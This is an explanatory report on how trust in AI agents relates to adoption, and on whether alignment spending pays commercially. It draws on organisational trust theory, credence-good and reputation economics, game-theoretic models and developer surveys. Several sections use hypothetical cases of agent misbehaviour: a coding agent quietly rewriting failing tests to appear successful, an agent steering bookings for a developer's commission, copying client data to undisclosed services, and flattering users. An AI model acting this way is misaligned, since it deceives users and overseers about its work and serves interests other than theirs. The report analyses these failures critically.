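# Trust in AI agents, adoption, and whether alignment work pays

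## What do trust, alignment and commercial advantage mean here?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over several steps by using tools, such as editing files, browsing the web or sending messages. It is built around a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. The companies that develop agents spend part of their research budget on alignment work, which is research and engineering meant to make a model do what its users and developers intend, including when nobody checks. Many developers and researchers claim that this spending pays for itself, because people trust a well-behaved agent more, use it more and keep paying for it. Others think alignment and safety work mostly slows products down and loses customers, or that buyers reward agents for seeming well behaved rather than for being so.

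The two sides often talk past each other because "trust", "alignment" and "advantage" each cover several different things.

### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

*ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, defines an agent as a system that keeps its state between interactions, makes multi-step plans, calls outside tools to carry them out, and acts without a person approving each step. By this definition, a chatbot lacks the tools and the lasting state.

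In practice, being an agent is a matter of degree. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) does not count ChatGPT on its own as an agent, but *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that ChatGPT can read a user's Google Drive once the user switches on a tool for it. A system's tools determine what it can do in the world, and its configuration determines how far it goes without asking. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, rates chat agents at levels 1 to 3 for autonomy and browser agents at levels 4 to 5, where people intervene little.

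An everyday example shows why the degree matters. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help plan a visit to her sister on the second weekend of May, and it suggests a train on the wrong Saturday. She will probably notice when she goes to buy the ticket, and will have lost a minute. Now suppose an agent with access to her browser, bank card and email makes the same mistake. It buys a non-refundable ticket, emails her sister the arrival time and moves a dentist's appointment that was in the way. She then has to buy another ticket, apologise to her sister and ring the dentist, who may have given her old slot away. The agent's mistake does more harm because it takes effect before anyone checks it, later steps build on it, and she can't undo all of them. It also causes third-party harm by inconveniencing the dentist, who is neither the agent's customer nor its developer.

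*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same difference in programming with an agent that writes a small patch to fix a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, she needs it to be correct and to fit the surrounding code, and she can catch it if it doesn't. If the agent commits the same patch without review, nobody will notice a subtle error until the software fails in use. The severity of a failure then matters most, along with the agent's consistency, since it will make its next decision unsupervised too. This is a conceptual argument, not an experiment, but it explains why trust matters more for agents than for chatbots, because users of agents hope to skip the checking that used to limit the damage.

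### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most psychological research on trust in AI starts from a theory of trust between people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness must rest on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts them, and it must hold whether or not she can monitor or control them. Trust in an AI agent is a person's willingness to depend on it when its failure would leave her worse off.

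Being willing to take a risk is different from taking it. Mayer and colleagues proposed that a person compares how much she trusts the other party with how much risk she sees in the situation, and goes ahead only if the trust is greater. A user might let an agent sort her photographs but keep it away from her savings account, with the same opinion of the agent in both cases. Trust also depends on the task, because someone can be good at one job and bad at another. In this model, monitoring is a way of avoiding the risk. A user who lets an agent write a report and then checks every figure is using the agent but not trusting it much.

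Adoption means starting to use or pay for an agent. Delegation means letting the agent act, with varying amounts of checking. A company can adopt an agent for its whole staff and delegate almost nothing to it, so it helps to treat the two separately.

Trustworthiness is how well the agent behaves, whatever people believe about it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, stress that perceived trustworthiness can differ from actual trustworthiness, since people can doubt a safe and reliable system or trust a bad one. Engineers can make an agent reliable, but trust is an impression that users form themselves, often from limited cues.

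Mayer and colleagues named ability, benevolence and integrity as the qualities people judge when deciding whether to trust. For an agent, ability would mean finishing the task, benevolence would mean working for the user rather than, for example, an advertiser, and integrity would mean sticking to rules the user finds acceptable, such as admitting that a step failed. Everett and colleagues similarly distinguish performance trust ("does it get the job done?") from moral trust ("is it good?"). Moral trust in this sense requires only that people judge the machine as if it had motives, whether or not it does.

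Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See (2004) stress this distinction in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how operators work with automated systems, because many things besides trust affect whether people rely on a machine. An operator may trust the automation but not have time to switch it on. Mayer and colleagues also note that people cooperate with those they do not trust when they have no alternative. Similarly, an employee whose company has told her to use a particular agent may rely on it without trusting it.

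Lee and See also explain why more trust is not always better. They call trust that exceeds what a system can do overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Their examples of overtrust include the pilots of an Airbus A320 who failed to take manual control while the autopilot crashed the plane, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of distrust is from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the potential benefits. For the developer of an agent, distrust means lost sales, but overtrust may well bring in sales at first and lead to accidents later.

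They call trust well calibrated when it matches the system's real capability. They also use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between better and worse systems. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. This seems to matter commercially, because if users can barely tell a careful agent from a careless one, a developer who makes a large improvement will gain little extra trust, even if the average level of trust is about right.

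Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes Annette Baier's view that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed, as when an alarm clock breaks. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this distinction to AI. Ryan grants that people can be confident in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it. But he concludes that they can only rely on it, because it has no goodwill and cannot be held responsible. He also worries that talk of "trustworthy AI" shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it.

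He may be right about the concept, but the economic question is about what customers feel and do, and customers don't use the word as philosophers do. Viehoff (2023) observes that people say they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, and Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Anyone who prefers "willingness to rely" can substitute it throughout without changing the question of whether it brings in money. Besides, the people in the company behind a commercial agent can betray a customer in the full sense of the word.

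### Three kinds of work

Customers do not benefit equally from everything that developers file under "alignment" and "safety".

Some alignment work makes the agent follow its user's intent. The woman in the train example had a particular weekend in mind, and she would surely have wanted to know that the ticket was non-refundable before the agent paid for it. An agent that understands this saves her money and trouble, and she can see that it does. Customers benefit from such work so directly that it is hard to distinguish from ordinary product quality.

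Other work aims to make the agent behave well when nobody is observing it. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to make failing tests pass. The agent can repair the program, or it can rewrite the tests so that they pass no matter what the program does. Unless the user looks closely, she sees the same passed tests in both cases. The honest repair benefits her largely by preventing accidents, but she can't count the accidents that didn't happen. Economists call a product a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it, and an agent's unobserved good behaviour is close to one.

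Other work aims to stop users from misusing the agent, for instance to commit fraud or break into computer systems. Most of the people this protects are third parties. Honest customers may notice it only as an inconvenience, such as a refusal or an identity check, because a security tester probing her own company's network asks for much the same help as a criminal would. But some customers benefit directly, such as a bank that offers an agent to the public and needs to prevent people from talking it into misbehaving.

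Alignment work includes making agents follow intent and making them behave well when unobserved. Safety work is broader and also includes safeguards against misuse, security, and testing before release. These distinctions matter because evidence that buyers pay more for an agent that follows instructions well does not show that they would pay for good behaviour they cannot see, let alone for refusals.

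### What counts as a commercial advantage

Alignment work gives a firm a commercial advantage if the firm ends up better off than it would have been without the work, after paying for it. Write *R* for the extra revenue that the work brings in, *C* for what it costs, and *L* for the sales lost through later releases or unwanted refusals. The work then pays when *R* > *C* + *L*. The trouble is that nobody observes *R*, because nobody gets to see the same firm selling the same agent without the work. Researchers have to make do with indirect measures:

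- Market share is the easiest figure to find, and perhaps the hardest to interpret, since it also moves with capability, marketing and distribution.
- Retention is the proportion of customers who are still paying after some period. It can reflect satisfaction, but also the nuisance of switching.
- Price shows an advantage when buyers pay more for one agent than for an equally capable rival.
- Delegation covers how many tasks users hand over, how much is at stake in them, and how much users check. Where a firm charges by use, more delegation by existing customers raises revenue even if no new customer arrives.

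### The claim as a chain

With these terms in place, the claim that alignment work pays becomes a chain of four links:

1. Alignment work changes how the agent behaves.
2. Better behaviour earns users' trust.
3. Trust raises adoption, and with it delegation.
4. Adoption repays the firm that did the work.

The chain can fail at any step. Training might improve an agent's behaviour only in the situations its developers thought to test, and change it little elsewhere. It might also make the agent less capable or more expensive to run, a drawback known as the alignment tax.

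Better behaviour does not earn trust if users cannot see it. Everett and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether people trust an AI system more when it is easier to interpret, even though many experts would want a trustworthy system to be interpretable. But a worse agent can win trust by flattering its users (sycophancy) or because its developer gives it a reassuring label. Everett and colleagues compare such labelling to companies presenting their products as greener than they are.

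People sometimes say they trust an AI system but don't use it, for instance because they see a high risk in using it. They also use systems they say they don't trust. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study, still a preprint, in which participants reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. Taking advice in an experiment is very different from buying a product, so the study shows only that reported trust and behaviour can differ. Adoption may also lead to trust. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, the outcome of each risk a person takes affects how they see the other party. Somebody who adopts an agent because it is cheap may come to trust it after months without a mishap. A survey would then find trust and adoption together, although trust did not cause the adoption.

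Finally, adoption can grow without repaying the firm that paid for the alignment work. The work may have cost more than it brought in. Competitors may copy the technique once it is public. If customers see AI agents as a single category, one developer's good conduct will also raise trust in all of them, including those whose developers spent nothing on alignment.

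## Why might an agent that behaves as intended earn more?

A reliable agent is worth more to its user, so she can justify paying more for it. How much more depends on what she does about its mistakes.

### A worked example of delegation

Suppose the owner of a small building firm uses an agent to pay her suppliers' invoices. Each invoice it handles correctly saves her $50 worth of work. If it makes an error she doesn't notice, such as paying a fraudster, she loses $500. She can check a payment before it goes out, which costs her $15 worth of time and catches 90% of errors. When she catches one, she has to handle the invoice herself, so the agent saves her nothing and she loses the $15.

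Write *p* for the share of invoices that the agent gets right. If she never checks, her average gain per invoice in dollars is

50*p* − 500(1 − *p*) = 550*p* − 500.

If she checks every invoice, she pays $15 each time but only a tenth of the errors get past her, so her average gain is

50*p* − 15 − 50(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 65.

| Reliability | Gain if she checks | Gain if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
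| 90% | $25.00 | −$5.00 |
| 95% | $30.00 | $22.50 |
| about 96.7% | $31.67 | $31.67 |
| 99% | $34.00 | $44.50 |

A check is worth making when it prevents more than $15 of losses on average. It prevents 0.9 × $500 × (1 − *p*), or $450(1 − *p*), which equals $15 when the agent gets one invoice in 30 wrong. So she should check only if the agent is less than about 96.7% reliable. Without checking, delegation loses money if the agent's reliability is below 500/550, or about 90.9%. With checking, the agent is worth using down to 65%.

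Now suppose the developer improves the agent from 95% to 99%. The most the owner can gain per invoice rises from $30 to $44.50. If she had kept checking, it would have risen by only $4. The other $10.50 comes from giving up the checks, which saves her $15 but lets through an extra $4.50 of errors. Much of the value of reliability therefore comes from the checking it saves. As a result, improvements of the same size can differ in value. Going from 90% to 94% is worth $4 per invoice, because she has to check in both cases, while going from 95% to 99% is worth $14.50.

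The developer can charge for that $14.50 only if the owner knows about the improvement. If she still believes the agent is 95% reliable, she will keep checking and gain only the $4. If the agent is 95% reliable but she believes it is 99% reliable, she will stop checking and gain $22.50 instead of $30. Her overtrust costs her $7.50 per invoice and costs the developer nothing until she finds out. That may take a while, since an agent that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of processing 20 invoices without an error. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has poor resolution because she has seen too few invoices.

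Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, base a theory of the whole economy on the same cost of checking. They argue that the cost of having machines do work keeps falling as computing power grows, while human time limits how far the cost of checking can fall. They think this explains why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first widely adopted AI products, since a person can check these in seconds. In their account, checking becomes the scarce resource as agents take on longer tasks, and they expect the advantage to go to companies that can verify what agents do and take responsibility for it.

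They also warn that deploying unchecked agents can be rational for a company while other people carry the risk. Suppose $300 of the $500 loss in the example falls on a supplier who doesn't get paid on time. The owner then counts only $200 per error, and stops checking once the agent is about 91.7% reliable. At 92%, for example, she gains $30 per invoice without checks and $29.40 with them. But if we count the supplier's losses too, delegation is worth only $6 per invoice without checks and $27 with them. Customers will therefore pay too little for reliability when much of the harm falls on third parties.

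### Reputation and repeat buying

A developer could save money by testing less and cutting its alignment budget, and hope that nobody notices. According to a long line of work in economics, it holds back because it wants to sell to the same customers again.

Klein and Leffler (1981) showed in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that a firm will keep its promises if cheating would lose it more in future profit than it gains now. Its price must therefore be well above the costs it could avoid by ceasing to produce, because otherwise it has too little future profit to lose. A higher price can protect the buyer by giving the firm more reason not to cheat.

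How high the price has to be depends on how fast customers find out. Suppose that skimping saves a developer $10 per customer per month, that it values next month's profit 3% less than this month's, and that customers leave for good as soon as they discover the skimping. If they discover it after *T* months, skimping doesn't pay as long as the honest developer's monthly profit per customer is at least

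10 × (0.97^(−*T*) − 1) dollars.

This comes to about 31 cents if customers find out after a month, $4.41 after a year, and $52 after five years. If they never find out, no profit margin is large enough.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) models markets in which buyers cannot observe quality before they buy. In the model, high-quality products sell at a premium above their cost. The premium deters sellers from cutting quality for a quick gain and compensates them for what they invested in their reputation. So if a developer known for careful agents charges more than its rivals, the higher price alone doesn't show that it has made more profit overall. Some or all of the premium may compensate it for the years in which it did careful work before buyers knew.

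*Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) showed that reputation is an imperfect substitute for seeing quality directly, because it rewards good quality only after a delay. When sellers choose their quality once and for all and buyers' expectations turn out to be right, quality ends up lower than it would be if buyers could see it. The delay probably matters a great deal for AI agents, because developers replace their models often. By the time a customer has learned how reliable one model is, she may be using another.

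### What happens when customers cannot see quality

Suppose half the agents on the market pay invoices correctly 99% of the time and half 95%, and the owner cannot tell them apart. She expects 97% on average, so her best option is not to check, and she will pay at most her expected gain of $33.50 per invoice. If the careful agent costs its developer $36 per invoice to provide, and the careless one $20, the careful agent's developer cannot cover its costs and either leaves the market or starts skimping. The owner then expects 95%, goes back to checking, and will pay at most $30. The careful agent was worth $44.50 to her, so both sides would have gained from trading at $40 if she could have recognised it.

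George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, the owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. AI agents differ from used cars because a developer decides how good its agent will be, while a car owner can only sell the car she has. Bad agents can therefore replace good ones without any developer leaving the market.

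Someone who buys a bad used car finds out when it starts breaking down, and can then warn her friends or claim on a warranty. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of a credence good, whose quality the buyer may never learn, even after using it. For example, a driver whose mechanic replaces a part and returns a working car usually can't tell whether the old part needed replacing. Repeat buying does little to protect her, because if she doesn't know the mechanic cheated her, she will go back to him.

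An agent can fail in ways that resemble the breakdown and in ways that resemble the unnecessary repair.

Customers notice some failures immediately, such as when an agent writes a program that doesn't run, asks for a file it already has, or refuses a harmless request. A developer that fixes these failures can expect its sales to benefit fairly soon, so it has a reason to fix them even without a special commitment to alignment.

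Other failures are noticed only later. The agent pays an invoice twice and an accountant finds the error at year-end, or it writes a patch with a flaw that appears months later under heavy use. By then the customer may not know whether the agent, an employee or another piece of software was at fault. But reputation can still reward quality to some extent. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) models buyers who judge quality imperfectly even after using a product. High-quality firms still had more customers, because fewer of their customers left dissatisfied and word of mouth brought in more new ones. Rogerson also found that higher fixed costs can lead to higher quality in equilibrium. The same may hold for AI, since developers spend heavily on training a model before they sell anything.

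Customers never see some failures. An agent might book a hotel because the hotel pays the developer a commission, when a better one across the street had a room at the same price. It might copy a client's personal details to a service the client never hears about. It might rewrite a failing test, as in the previous section's coding example, and leave a flaw that nobody happens to trigger. A developer earns nothing extra from customers for preventing such failures unless someone buyers trust inspects and certifies agents.

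A developer could even lose sales by preventing failures that customers can't see. A coding agent that can't make a test pass might quietly rewrite the test and appear to have succeeded. If a developer trains its agent to report the failure instead, a customer who compares the two agents over a week may conclude that the honest one is worse.

### When users and developers respond to each other

The line between failures that customers see and failures they don't is not fixed, since people can look harder. But checking costs something, and how much people check affects how developers behave. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, modelled this as a game in which users and developers keep adapting to one another. They treat trust as checking less often. In the main simulations, a user and a developer deal with each other for ten rounds. The developer supplies either a safe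 system or an unsafe one, and the user follows one of five strategies:

- Always adopt the system and never check it.
- Never adopt it.
- Play tit for tat: adopt at first, check every round, and adopt again only if the developer behaved safely in the previous round.
- Relax after a good record: play tit for tat until there have been three safe rounds in a row, then keep adopting and check only a quarter of the time. If a check turns up unsafe behaviour, go back to tit for tat.
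- Give up after a bad record: play tit for tat until there have been three unsafe rounds in a row, then stay away and check only a quarter of the time. If a check shows that the developer has improved, go back to tit for tat.

In each round, a developer earns 4 units when a user adopts its system. The user gains 4 if the system is safe and loses 0.8 if it is unsafe. Making the system safe costs the developer 0.5. A developer with customers pays a penalty if its system is unsafe, which represents fines or legal liability. Each check costs the user something.

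With a penalty of 0.1, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round and an unsafe one earns 3.9 when users never check. When users play tit for tat, the unsafe developer makes one sale and then loses the customer, so it averages 0.39 per round over ten rounds, while the safe developer still earns 3.5. These payoffs imply that if every user is at least willing to try the system, the safe developer earns more as long as more than about 11% of users check, and this incentive to be safe also protects the users who don't.

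This protection weakens over time. When developers are safe, a user who never checks does better than one who does, because she gets the same benefit without the effort. Users copy whoever is doing well, so checking becomes rarer until unsafe developers can profit again. This decline is slower if users check less often once a developer has a good record. Such a user makes 4.75 checks on average over ten rounds with a safe developer, compared with ten under strict tit for tat, so she has less reason to stop checking altogether.

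Bashir and colleagues found three outcomes that can last. In the first, everybody adopts and developers are safe. This is stable only if the penalty for being unsafe is greater than the cost of being safe, since nobody is checking any more and only the penalty deters developers from being unsafe. In the second, everybody adopts and developers are unsafe. This is stable if the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety and unsafe systems still do users some good. In the third, unsafe systems do users more harm than good, nobody adopts, and developers stay unsafe. A large penalty alone does not get a market out of the third outcome, because a developer that became safe would bear the cost and still have no customers.

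How the market develops depends largely on the cost of checking. In one set of simulations, the penalty was 0.1, well below the cost of safety. When checks cost little, developers soon became safe. When a check cost 0.5, the market cycled as users relaxed, developers took advantage, and users became vigilant again. When it cost 1, most users at first adopted without checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed. The good outcome with low-cost checks may not last, because the same paper's stability analysis implies that users who check constantly will eventually be replaced by users who don't.

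These exact thresholds shouldn't be taken too seriously. In another version, simulated users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying each other. Safe behaviour survived when a check cost 1, because enough users kept checking some of the time, but collapsed when a check cost 2. With more random experimentation, 56% of developers remained safe even at a cost of 2. In both versions, though, expensive checks were bad for safety. In a third version, with small populations and some randomness, adding the two strategies that adjust checking to the developer's record raised adoption at every checking cost and penalty tested.

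This suggests that a developer might win more business by making an agent easy to check, for instance with clear logs of what it did, than by asking customers to trust it. But the model assumes that a check always reveals the truth, and Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they left out cases where users see only some of the incidents. For failures that no check would find, the model gives no reason to expect that vigilant users will keep developers honest, which leaves only the penalty to do so.

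### Competition between developers who want different things

The model also leaves out competition between developers. In the model, a user who is unhappy with her developer can only stay away, but in a real market she could go to a competitor. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, this competition serves her almost as well as a perfectly aligned AI system would, even if no provider's goals exactly match hers.

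Their example is a doctor who consults AI models about treatment. Each model comes from a drug company that wants the patient to get better but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. No single model is aligned with the doctor, who cares only about the patient. But if every company that makes a relevant drug offers a model, the desire for sales adds the same amount to the average of their goals whichever drug the doctor prescribes, because exactly one company makes the sale. Only concern for the patient then affects how the drugs rank on that average.

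The general assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own. In mathematical terms, her goals lie approximately in the convex hull of theirs. If each provider's goals are a point on a map, the convex hull of two providers is the straight line between their points, and the convex hull of three is the triangle they form. The user's goals need not be near any corner, as long as they are inside the triangle or close to it. Adding providers who want different things makes the shape larger, so her goals are more likely to fall inside.

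It is less obvious why this should help the doctor, since she deals with individual companies and not with their average. In the simplest version of the model, each provider commits to a way of answering questions, and the doctor tries them all and picks the one that serves her best. Suppose the market has settled, meaning that no provider wants to change what it offers, but the doctor is getting poor advice. Any provider could win her by offering perfectly aligned advice. If none does, they must all like the present situation at least as well as one in which she gets perfect advice. The present situation must then also rate at least as well by the weighted average of their goals. But that average matches the doctor's own goals, and she would clearly prefer perfect advice, so the market cannot have settled while she was getting poor advice.

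If the average differs from the user's goals by at most *ε*, on a scale from 0 to 1, she ends up at most 2*ε* worse off than with a perfectly aligned provider. Collina and colleagues prove similar results for a user who consults all the models before she decides, but these results require further conditions on what she can learn from the models.

They also tested whether the assumption is plausible. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that stood in for the user, and then under 100 rewordings of that prompt that stood in for imperfectly aligned providers. The best weighted average of the 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single one. When they used people's average film ratings as the user's goals, the reduction was about 71%. The weights mattered, since for films a simple average did worse than the best single provider. They also compared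 the opinions of nine language models with real survey answers, and combinations of models matched the answers better than single models did. Combining models therefore does get closer to what people want, but differences between rewordings of a prompt are mostly noise, whereas companies have commercial motives, and many may share the same ones.

The assumption seems most likely to fail when the companies share a motive. If a patient would do best with no drug, every company loses when the doctor learns this, so no weighting of the companies will cancel out their desire for sales. AI developers might share a similar motive. If they all charge by use, they all gain when an agent takes more steps than it needs, and no rival has a reason to stop it. The assumption can also fail because a company is missing. If the maker of the best drug doesn't offer a model, no company in the market has a special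 interest in recommending that drug to balance the others' interest in recommending their own.

The proof also requires the user to know how well each provider serves her and to make the best possible use of what it tells her. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is stylised in this respect. The requirement is not met for credence goods, and if a user mistook flattery for good service, providers would compete to flatter her.

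The providers also have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The prosecutor wants a conviction, the defence lawyer wants an acquittal, and their goals add up to the judge's goal of a correct verdict. Two defendants in three are guilty. If each lawyer acts as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor does best by revealing nothing, because the odds already favour conviction, and the defence lawyer does best by presenting half of the guilty defendants as innocent. The judge then scores 5/3 on average, compared with 2 under full information. So opposite biases aren't enough by themselves, and each provider also has to worry that the other will win the judge over with better information.

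None of this implies that the best-aligned provider earns the most. The theoretical model has no prices, and a drug company benefits from each prescription of its drug whether or not the doctor used its AI model. The doctor gets good advice because any provider could offer it, so offering it doesn't set a provider apart.

The result is also limited to a single user or a group of users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who want different things, and finds that much depends on whether providers can treat users differently. Some products keep a memory of each customer and adapt to her, while others, such as models that anyone can download, behave the same way for everyone.

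If providers can personalise, a version of the original guarantee holds for each user separately, under two conditions. Each provider's interests must split into a part for each user, and for any given user, some weighted combination of the parts that concern her must come close to her own goals. If she is getting poor service, some provider can then gain by offering her something better, without changing what anyone else gets.

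With a single model for everyone, the same condition is not enough. Collina and colleagues construct a market with two providers and two users who both need the same information. Each provider would like to inform one of the users, but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. Because neither can tell one user anything without telling both, both providers reveal nothing. Neither has a reason to change, although both users would be much better off if either provider shared the information. A stricter condition, that each provider's goals are a weighted combination of what its users want, rules this out under some assumptions about what providers can communicate. Even then, one new user can ruin the service for existing ones if a provider wants to keep the newcomer ignorant. With personalised models, existing users keep their guarantee when new ones arrive.

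Collina and colleagues compare this with a pricing result that Thisse and Vives published in 1988. When rival firms can set a separate price for each customer, they compete for every customer and drive prices down to cost. Customers gain, but the firms earn less than they would if none of them could price this way.

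## Does trust lead people to adopt agents, or does use come first?

A developer benefits from its customers' trust only if that trust changes what they do. Surveys regularly find that people who trust AI agents also say they want to use them. But the use of AI at work has risen fast without a clear matching rise in trust, and some people seem to trust a tool only after using it for a while.

### How acceptance studies work

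Much of the evidence that trust leads to adoption comes from research on technology acceptance. Researchers use a questionnaire to ask people how much they agree with several statements about each thing being measured, such as trust or usefulness, and combine the answers into a score for each. They then draw a path model, a diagram with arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects, and estimate the strength of each arrow. The last arrow usually points to people's stated intention to use the technology, because a questionnaire can't record what they do afterwards.

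Zhao, You and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Consumers Trust and Accept AI Agents?*, used this method with 632 adults in China, recruited through Baidu's online survey platform. Participants read a definition of AI agents and a forecast that within five years agents could help them with almost anything. They then imagined a near future in which agents were their "intelligent partners" and rated their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale.

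The model contains three kinds of trust. Cognitive trust comes from reasoning about what agents can do, affective trust comes from feelings about them, and overall trust is a general willingness to rely on them. Overall trust predicted acceptance with a coefficient of 0.543. This means that if two people had the same cognitive and affective trust, but one had overall trust one standard deviation higher, the model would predict her acceptance to be 0.543 standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically differ from the average.)

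The other two kinds of trust, cognitive and affective, predicted acceptance both directly and through overall trust. Cognitive trust had a direct coefficient of 0.205. Its indirect coefficient was about 0.19, the product of the coefficients linking cognitive trust to overall trust and overall trust to acceptance (0.342 × 0.543). The total was roughly 0.39 for cognitive trust and about 0.34 for affective trust. The model accounted for 64% of the variation in acceptance.

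This is weaker evidence that trust leads to adoption than it appears. "Acceptance" here was a score from five statements about people's attitudes and intentions towards products they were only imagining, and nobody had to pay for an agent or give it access to their email.

### Why stated trust and stated intention prove little

People can say they would use an agent and never do so. A person may sincerely intend to use a shopping agent, then change her mind when it asks for her card number. Another may intend to avoid agents but start using one when her employer installs it. Researchers sometimes use evidence about intentions to support claims about adoption without noting the difference. For example, *How do consumers perceive virtual agents with behavioral realism?* calls trust a key predictor of technology adoption, but the finding it then cites about AI concerns people's intentions.

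Each person also rates her trust and her intention in the same sitting. Someone who is cheerful about technology, or who tends to agree with questionnaire statements, will score high on both. Zhao and colleagues checked for this and found that a single underlying factor could account for 41% of the variation in all the answers. They found this reassuring because it was below the customary limit of 50%, but it could still reflect a good deal of shared bias. The strongest path in their model (0.692) ran from accepting agents to expecting them to be ethical and transparent. It isn't obvious why accepting agents should make people more demanding, and a general tendency to agree might explain part of this result.

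The researchers also based the direction of the arrows on their theory, not on the data. In a model with only trust and acceptance, both measured in standard deviations, the coefficient is the same in either direction because it equals the correlation between the two. Larger models are more complicated, but a good fit still doesn't establish which way an arrow should point. About 94% of the participants had already used AI products, so some of their trust could have come from using them.

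Trust and use can also go together because both depend on something else, such as how useful the agent is. Suppose a company has 100 people who find an agent useful and 100 who find it useless. In the first group, 80% trust the agent and 80% use it. In the second, 20% trust it and 20% use it. Within each group, trust has no effect on use. Yet across both groups, 68 of the 100 people who trust the agent use it, compared with 32 of the 100 who don't. A survey that didn't ask about usefulness would make trust appear to have a large effect on use.

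Zhao and colleagues did ask about perceived benefits, and their results suggest that this problem is real. In a separate analysis, cognitive trust accounted for only about 52% of the association between perceived benefit and acceptance. Much of the rest may reflect that people want useful things. The main model has no direct path from benefit to acceptance, so its trust coefficients may partly reflect the appeal of usefulness.

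### Developers use AI that they don't fully trust

Software developers took up AI agents early, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has surveyed them about both use and trust. According to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023. The figures for the following years are:

| Year | Use AI tools | Trust their output | View them favourably |
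|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 62% | about 40% | 72% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 60% |
| 2026 | 83% | not comparable | 62% |

Stack Overflow's chief executive gave the 2024 trust figure in an interview for McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*. The 2026 usage figure follows from TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, which reports that 17.2% of respondents used no AI tools.

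Between 2024 and 2025, use rose while trust and goodwill fell. In the Stack Overflow (2025) survey, more developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it, and only 3% trusted it highly. When asked about agents, 87% were concerned about the accuracy of the information they give and 81% about security and privacy. Even so, agent use went from 31% in that survey to 59% in a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026.

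The apparent recovery in trust in 2026 may reflect a change in the survey question. Stack Overflow (2026) announced that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, up from 31% the year before. In 2025, developers rated their trust in the accuracy of AI output on a scale from high trust to high distrust. In 2026, they chose the statement that fitted them best, and 48% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". A developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could have chosen this a year later without changing her mind. That answer also hardly describes trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, since it depends on checking. Only 6.6% said they trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions, and 12.3% didn't trust it for most work tasks.

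The other columns also need some caution. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents volunteer for the survey, mostly after seeing it on Stack Overflow's own channels, and that the usage question changed in 2026. Stack Overflow says that a new neutral option affected the 2025 answers about trust. The company also gains if people believe that AI is popular but needs better sources, because it markets a knowledge product for companies that use AI and licenses the answers programmers post on its site to AI developers as a way to improve "AI performance and trust".

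Other surveys also show high use alongside limited trust. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 report (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*). Of these, 90% used AI at work and 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced, according to a software vendor's press release (Mittelstand Cafe, *KI-generierter Code verschiebt den Aufwand vom Schreiben zum Prüfen*). Google sells AI coding tools, as do DORA's collaborators GitHub and GitLab (Kim and Harvey, 2025, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*), so these companies have more reason to publicise the 90% than the 30%. Among the general public, the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which sells advice on adopting and governing AI, found in 2025 that 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it.

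In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, developers who liked AI more also used it more. Those who mostly used AI for a given task rated AI tools above 5 on average on a six-point favourability scale, while those who didn't plan to use it for that task averaged about 4 or less. But favourability doesn't explain why use grew between 2024 and 2025, because developers as a whole hadn't come to like AI better. Over that period, the tools improved and employers began to expect people to use them.

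Even between groups, higher trust doesn't always go with higher use. People who were still learning to code trusted AI the most in 2025, at 37%, but 40% of all learners used it daily, compared with 56% of professionals in their first five years, of whom 34% trusted it. The most likely reason is that professionals have more code to write.

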